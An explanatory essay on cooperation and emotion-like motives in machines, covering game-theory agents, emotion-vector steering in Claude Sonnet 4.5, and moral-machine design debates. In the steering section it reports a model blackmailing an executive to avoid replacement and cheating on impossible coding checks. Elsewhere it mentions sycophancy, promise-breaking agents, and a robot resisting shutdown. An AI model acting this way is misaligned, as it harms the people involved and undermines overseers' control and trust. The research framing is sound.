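De Melo and colleagues speak only metaphorically when they compare a model that answers immediately with a person acting on impulse, and a reasoning model with a person exercising cognitive control. A model that writes out its reasoning performs more computation and produces text that can influence its answer, but it isn't necessarily overriding an impulse. The difference between GPT-4o's answers with and without reasoning therefore doesn't show that it felt an urge to give and resisted it.

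The comparison also fails in the other direction, because control doesn't always require much reasoning. The promise-keeper already knows what he has to do but finds it hard to do. And a model that answers at once may have done some calculation without writing it down, so it isn't necessarily acting on anything like emotion.

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. De Melo and colleagues warn that it could be a justification made up afterwards, and Yadav and colleagues give a similar warning about the thoughts they recorded. The bonus experiment is better evidence about o3 than what o3 wrote about bargaining chips, because the experiment shows what changed o3's behaviour.

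Whether reasoning makes an agent more or less cooperative depends on the agent's goal. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a player who contributes 100 points loses 50 overall, and the other three players gain 50 each. The machine based on Railton's proposal, which gives other players' points a weight *w*, should contribute when 150*w* is greater than 50, or when *w* is above 1/3. Careful reasoning will therefore lead it to keep its points if *w* is zero and to contribute them if *w* is 1/2. In the second case, a mistake in the calculation might lead it to keep them.

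Experimenters can change a model's apparent goal to some extent by describing one. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) told GPT-3.5 to play an altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish character. Its choices changed to match, most clearly in a single dictator game. But a model doesn't always adopt the goal it is given. Experimenters told o3 to maximise the whole group's revenue, yet it shared much more once it was paid to share.

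## Building machines with and without emotion-like motives

Telling a language model to work for the group doesn't guarantee that it will, as o3's behaviour showed. Engineers can also try to build in a tendency to cooperate. They could make the machine good at judging partners and striking deals, or give it an emotion-like motive, such as a guilt penalty.

### Reading intentions and making agreements

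The computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira has worked on both approaches. In *Software sans Emotions but with Ethical Discernment*, he argues, like Davenport, that moral abilities don't depend on a particular material. He and The Anh Han study which abilities support cooperation by simulating populations of very simple agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. Agents tend to copy others who score well, so successful strategies spread.

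*Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, by Han and Pereira, reviews results on agents that recognise intentions by judging from a partner's past behaviour whether it is trying to cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents did better than tit for tat, even when they lost points for recognising intentions and players sometimes made the wrong move by accident. Tit for tat punishes accidental and deliberate defections alike, while an agent that can tell them apart can leave the accidental ones unpunished.

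Other agents proposed an agreement before playing. The proposer paid to arrange it, and a partner who accepted and then defected owed compensation. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 4, and arranging the agreement costs the proposer 1. If the compensation is 5, a partner who defects ends up with −1 instead of the 3 points it would have got by cooperating. The proposer ends up with 3, the same as two cooperators each get without an agreement. This compensation equals the benefit of cooperation plus the cost of the agreement, and Han and Pereira found that raising it much beyond that sum brought no further improvement.

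Agreements aren't worth making when they are too much trouble to arrange. Han and Pereira ask whether anyone would draw up a legal contract to share a cake. They suggest that agents rely on recognising intentions when they can do so confidently, and arrange agreements otherwise. In public goods games where some players refused to commit, limiting those players' share of the benefits usually worked better than calling off the project, especially in large groups.

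None of this requires anything like an emotion, but it mostly produces calculated cooperation. A partner who cooperates to avoid paying compensation is in Ben's position, and has no reason to cooperate with someone who can't enforce the agreement. Recognising intentions doesn't solve this, because a swindler also benefits from knowing who is trustworthy.

### S#, an algorithm that cooperates with people

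Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, wanted an algorithm that could cooperate with both people and other programs. They compared 25 existing algorithms in a wide range of two-player games, and only one, S++, did well on every measure. It soon learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but it reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with one another either.

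The researchers then added the ability to exchange simple messages, and called the result S# (pronounced "S sharp"). It works as follows:

1. Before playing, S# uses the rules of the game to work out a set of strategies. Some of them aim for a particular split of the points and punish a partner who departs from it.
2. It estimates the most that each strategy could earn, and sets aside those that fall short of its current target.
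3. It looks among the remaining strategies for ones that fit the plan its partner last proposed.
4. It picks one, sends messages from a fixed list to explain its plan, and follows the strategy for several rounds.
5. It adjusts its target towards what it has just earned, and returns to step 2.

If *m* is the number of rounds and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, the adjustment is

new target = *λ*ᵐ × old target + (1 − *λ*ᵐ) × average earnings

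Suppose *λ*ᵐ is 0.9, the target is 3 points a round and S# has been earning 1. The target then falls to 2.8. If the poor results continue, the target keeps falling until less ambitious strategies qualify.

In the last of three user studies, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and S# and between pairs of people. Pairs of S# did better than either. S# seldom abandoned cooperation once it had established it, and it usually did what it said it would. Many human players broke promises or stopped cooperating with a cooperative partner, and those who stopped almost always lost points as a result. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had maintained cooperation and kept their promises as consistently.

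S# therefore behaves much like the promise-keeper in a long game, but it doesn't treat a promise as a reason to act. Its messages are reliable because they describe what it already plans to do. It also inherits S++'s habit of exploiting weaker opponents. In one game, S++ first tried to bully its partner and turned to fair strategies only when that failed, so a partner who gave in would have kept getting the worse share.

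Language models can now hold a conversation before a game instead of choosing messages from a list. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play ten Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a new partner. In one version, the researchers told participants whether their partners were people or machines. Some machines had instructions to be selfish, some to help their partner, and some to be fair, which meant balancing their own interest against the common interest with a slight preference for their own. People cooperated with the fair machines about as often as with other people, and less often with the other two kinds. The main results were the same in a second version, where participants weren't told what their partners were.

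The helpful agents always kept their word, and some participants took advantage of them. The fair agents occasionally broke promises, yet participants rated them as more trustworthy than human partners. Machines can evidently win people's cooperation without being completely honest, so a designer who measured only cooperation could end up with a machine that sometimes deceives people.

### Simulated guilt

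Pereira and Han have also tried giving agents a simple form of guilt. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) gives each agent a counter that goes up by 1 whenever the agent does something it classes as wrong. When the counter reaches a threshold, the agent has to give up some of its payoff to bring the counter down again, and it may also start cooperating. An agent with an infinite threshold never feels guilty in this sense, while an agent with a threshold of zero feels guilty after its first defection.

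The points from Ana and Ben's game show why this sort of guilt can be a handicap. Suppose two agents play ten rounds, both defect in the first, and feeling guilty deducts 1 point. If both then feel guilty and cooperate, each finishes with 27 points, whereas two agents without guilt defect throughout and get 10 each. But if only one feels guilty, it finishes with 0 points and its partner gets 46. In a population where everyone mixes with everyone else, guilt-prone agents would soon die out.

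Agents that feel guilt do better when their guilt depends on their partner's. Cimpeanu and colleagues call an agent's guilt "social" if it feels guilty only when its partner also feels guilty after doing wrong. Against a partner without guilt, this agent keeps defecting, so both get about 10 points and the partner gains nothing from its lack of guilt. This requires the agent to see whether its partner feels guilty. Observing the partner and feeling guilt both take points away from the agent, and if either takes too many, guilt is no longer an advantage.

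Whether guilt survives also depends on whom agents interact with. In the simulations, an agent copied another with a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^(−*D*)), where *D* is how many more points the other agent had earned. It copied an equally successful agent half the time and one that was 2 points ahead 88% of the time. When agents dealt only with their neighbours in a network, guilt-prone agents formed clusters and mostly met one another. Even guilt that did not depend on the partner could then survive, because the clusters protected guilt-prone agents from exploiters.

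Guilt has to penalise the agent, or it gives the agent no reason to stop defecting. A penalty also helps to show that remorse is genuine. Han and Pereira found that apologies settled conflicts only when the apologising agent sacrificed enough, and that agents who accepted compensation but never gave any could undermine the system for everyone else. Apologies worked much better between agents who had made an agreement first.

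A designer can build guilt into a machine without waiting for it to evolve, but selection may still act on it afterwards. If a company's guilt-prone negotiating agent keeps losing money to agents without guilt, the company will probably replace it. Making guilt visible to other agents is harder with real programs than in a simulation, because a company could show its partners one program and run another.

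Pereira describes these agents as having no emotions, although he calls their strategies "emotions" in quotation marks. They do have an emotion-like motive. The guilt mechanism changes what the agent does as guilt might, but it consists only of a counter, a threshold and a penalty. It also responds only to acts that the designer has labelled as wrong, so it can't help the agent recognise a wrong that nobody anticipated.

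### Penalties for inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, put emotion-like motives into agents that learned for themselves. They borrowed a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had used it to explain why people give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. If *N* players receive rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the value of the outcome to player *i* is

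*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *α*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − *β*/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0)

The sums run over all the other players *j*. The first penalty applies when others have more than player *i*, and works roughly like envy. The second applies when player *i* has more than others, and works roughly like guilt. The numbers *α* and *β* set the strength of each penalty.

Hughes and colleagues got their best results when the penalty for being behind, *α*, was 5 and the penalty for being ahead, *β*, was 0.05. Suppose one of five players has 10 apples and the rest have 6 each. The rich player is ahead of the others by 4 apples on average and loses 0.05 for each, so its 10 apples are worth 9.8 to it. A player with 6 apples is behind by 1 apple on average and loses 5, so its apples are worth 1 to it.

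The agents lived in a small video game, where they ate apples at different moments. Comparing rewards at a single instant would have made little sense, so the researchers gave each player a running total in which recent apples counted for more than old ones, and applied the penalties to those totals. They tested the two penalties in two games with five players each:

- **Cleanup:** apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply.
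- **Harvest:** apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never return to an area that the players have stripped bare.

Ordinary learning agents failed at both the cleaning game and Harvest. The guilt-like penalty solved the cleaning problem, and in successful groups two of the five players regularly did the cleaning. It helped only slightly in Harvest, where the envy-like penalty worked much better. Players could fine one another, and a single envious player who fined the greedy ones was enough to protect the orchard. But the fines were wasteful, because each took 50 points from its target.

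These penalties seem to work because they arrive early. An agent that eats too many apples now may not learn that this causes a shortage much later, but it receives the penalty straight away. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. This supports Frank's idea that guilt makes up for the weak influence of future consequences on present choices, although the evidence comes from artificial agents, not people.

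Both penalties also bring new problems. Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since they succeeded only when most of the group had the same motive. A machine that dislikes inequality may reduce it by harming those who have more. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, though they gained nothing by it.

### Emotion concepts inside language models

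Researchers can now study emotion-like motives without writing them into a formula. A language model learns to predict human writing, and representing emotions helps it do so because an angry customer writes differently from a contented one. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that such representations were consistent across several languages and used them to change the emotional tone of text. The next question was whether they affect what a model does as well as how it writes.

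Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated this at Anthropic using the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each emotion, without using the word itself. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally, as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting direction in the model's activations an emotion vector.

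The vectors responded to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose towards a dangerous level. To test whether the vectors influenced behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted them while the model ran, which is called steering. A steering strength of 0.05 means that the added vector is 5% of the activations' usual size.

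In one test, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that an early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials without steering, though the released version rarely does so. In another test, the model was given a coding task with a set of checks that was impossible to pass, and the researchers counted how often it cheated.

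| Steering | Blackmail (strength 0.05) | Cheating on code (strength 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | about 70% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | about 5% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | about 10% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | about 65% |

This is strong evidence that the representations help to cause the behaviour, because the researchers changed nothing else. Stronger steering did not always increase the behaviour. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Steering towards "desperate" could also make the model cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone reading the text wouldn't have noticed.

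Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also caused problems, making it more likely to flatter users and agree with them, while steering away from these emotions made it harsh. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but with the "loving" vector added, it praised the user's gift.

Studies of other models suggest that emotion is an unreliable way to control a model's behaviour. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that steering small models sometimes changed their choices in games the way emotions change people's, but the effect varied with the model and the game, and was occasionally reversed. In *Social Priors* (2026), steering Qwen3-32B with a "disgust" direction changed a measure of prosocial answers by up to 36 percentage points in some layers of the network,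 but hardly at all in later ones.

Emotional wording can also sway a model without any steering. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotions to descriptions of the same act. Seven models judged the act more acceptable when the emotions were positive and less acceptable when they were negative. In one set of cases, this reversed up to 20% of judgments. More capable models were less susceptible.

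### Why influencing behaviour is not the same as feeling

A novelist can use her idea of a character's jealousy to decide what the character does next without being jealous herself. A language model could use a representation of desperation in the same way, to predict what a desperate assistant would do. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model used the same emotion vectors for itself, the user and people in stories. These vectors tended to track the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood. The researchers say that the model has "functional emotions", but they don't claim that it feels them.

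Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, separates what a state does from what it is like to be in it. Steering provides evidence only about what the state does. It would produce the same result in a system that felt desperate and in one that felt nothing, provided both used the representation in the same way, so it doesn't show either that the model feels desperate or that it feels nothing.

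Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubt that "functional emotion" is the right name even for the first. They point out that fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They accept that something without a body could have emotions, but they think Claude's vectors only change what it writes and don't reorganise how it thinks. This is a fair challenge to the evidence so far, but it is less convincing as a claim about what the model can't do. A language model draws on different parts of a text depending on the content, and the steering experiments didn't measure whether emotion vectors changed which parts it used.

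Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examines whether language models have states that work like pleasure and displeasure. One team showed models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier, but the models hadn't taken part in those conversations, because the researchers had inserted the transcripts. Williams argues that such results could reflect a preference, a judgment about which conversation was better, or role-play. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a similar reading of the emotion vectors, in which they are evidence of what models have imitated, not of consciousness.

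Steering towards "calm" reduces blackmail whichever interpretation is correct, so the question may not matter to someone trying to prevent it. But it matters a great deal to Véliz, who thinks that only a being that can feel can be a moral agent.

### Built-in care or explicit principles

Some researchers want machines to have something much closer to human concern. In *Outline of a sensory-motor perspective on intrinsically moral agents* (2016), Christian Balkenius and colleagues proposed that a robot's morality should develop from its own body and experience. The robot would start with simple internal values, such as a need to avoid damage, and learn moral emotions by interacting with others and watching them. They hoped such robots would be capable of guilt, pride and compassion.

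In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore, Damasio and colleagues argued that engineers were teaching machines to recognise and imitate emotions without giving them feelings, and that this would produce sociopaths. They proposed making robots vulnerable, so that a robot with something to lose could respond to harm in others. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts", because a mother caring for her baby is the only example we have of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one control it.

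Care of this kind might help in situations that the rules don't cover, since a machine that cared about people would have a reason to protect them even when its designers hadn't imagined the situation. But vulnerability also gives a machine a reason to protect itself, and a robot that fears damage might resist someone who tried to switch it off. Zare thinks that real moral character needs a body with something at stake, a continuous history and a unified sense of self, but warns that a system could have all of these and still pursue indefensible ends.

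Maternal care has its own faults, since parents favour their own children and overrule them. A care robot's owner is an adult, but a motherly robot might hide his medicine in his food if he decides to stop taking it. The "loving" vector's effect on flattery also suggests a risk that a machine which seems to care about people will tell them what they want to hear.

Other designers prefer explicit principles and human oversight. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being switched off and fail at a task rather than bypass the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well models would follow it.

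Written principles are easier to inspect and correct than a learned feeling, but they have gaps. A machine that always defers to the people in charge is only as good as those people. Oversight works like the threat of retaliation in a long repeated game, so a selfish machine might obey the rules only while people are watching it.

OpenAI combines the two approaches to some extent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, describes how its models should behave in terms of five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should use judgment where their instructions don't cover a case, within firm boundaries set by the company. "Care" here is a standard of conduct and doesn't require an emotion. The combination should cover more cases than rules alone, but when the values conflict,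 someone has to trust the model's judgment.

The table applies each design to the care robot.

| Design | How the robot could fail |
|---|---|
| Agreements with penalties | It neglects its owner when nobody can check on it. |
| Bargaining, as in S# | It takes advantage of a confused owner who always gives in. |
| Guilt penalty | It avoids every act on its list of wrongs and commits one that isn't on the list. |
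| Inequity aversion | It divides its time equally between two patients when one needs far more help. |
| Built-in care | It overrules its owner for his own good. |
| Explicit principles and oversight | It does nothing in an emergency that its rules don't cover, or obeys a relative who means him harm. |
| Firm boundaries with values | It tells his daughter about a missed dose because it gives his privacy less weight than he would. |

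### Arvan's trilemma and the case for not building moral machines

Arvan thinks that every kind of artificial moral agent is dangerous in its own way. An "inhuman" one, which lacks a human understanding of its rules, may follow them to inhumane conclusions. S# and the agents with penalties are all of this kind. A "better-human" one would understand morality somewhat as we do but without some of our faults. Arvan worries that removing one fault can make another worse. For example, a machine with no favouritism but ordinary human overconfidence might impose a mistaken principle on everyone, where a person would have hesitated out of loyalty to a friend.

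The third kind, a "human-like" agent, would have a moral psychology like ours. Balkenius and Christov-Moore aim at something close to this. Arvan expects that such a machine would repeat human wrongdoing and would probably be conscious and have interests of its own. Switching it off might then wrong it, and people would have to ask how much control they were entitled to have over it, as well as how to keep that control.

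The trilemma is a useful warning against assuming that adding or removing emotion will make a machine safe. It doesn't show that the three dangers are equally serious or that nobody can reduce them, and Arvan leaves open whether they can be overcome. The third danger also depends on whether a human-like moral psychology has to be conscious, and Semler would deny that it does.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins question whether anyone should build moral machines. They examine the usual reasons for doing so, including that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that the public would trust them more and that they might reason better than people. They find none of these convincing and call for a halt to selling such machines until someone offers better reasons. A machine that can hurt people doesn't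 necessarily need moral judgment. Lift doors, for example, can crush a passenger, and the solution is a sensor that stops them closing.

Their argument works well for machines with a narrow job. A robot that only dispenses medicine doesn't have to weigh its owner's privacy against his health if he and his daughter agree beforehand which missed doses it should report. The argument is harder to apply to a language model that millions of people consult about their families, work and health. Its developers can't settle every moral question in advance, and even a refusal to answer may leave someone without help. They can still partly follow van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice by keeping the model out of decisions that people could make themselves.
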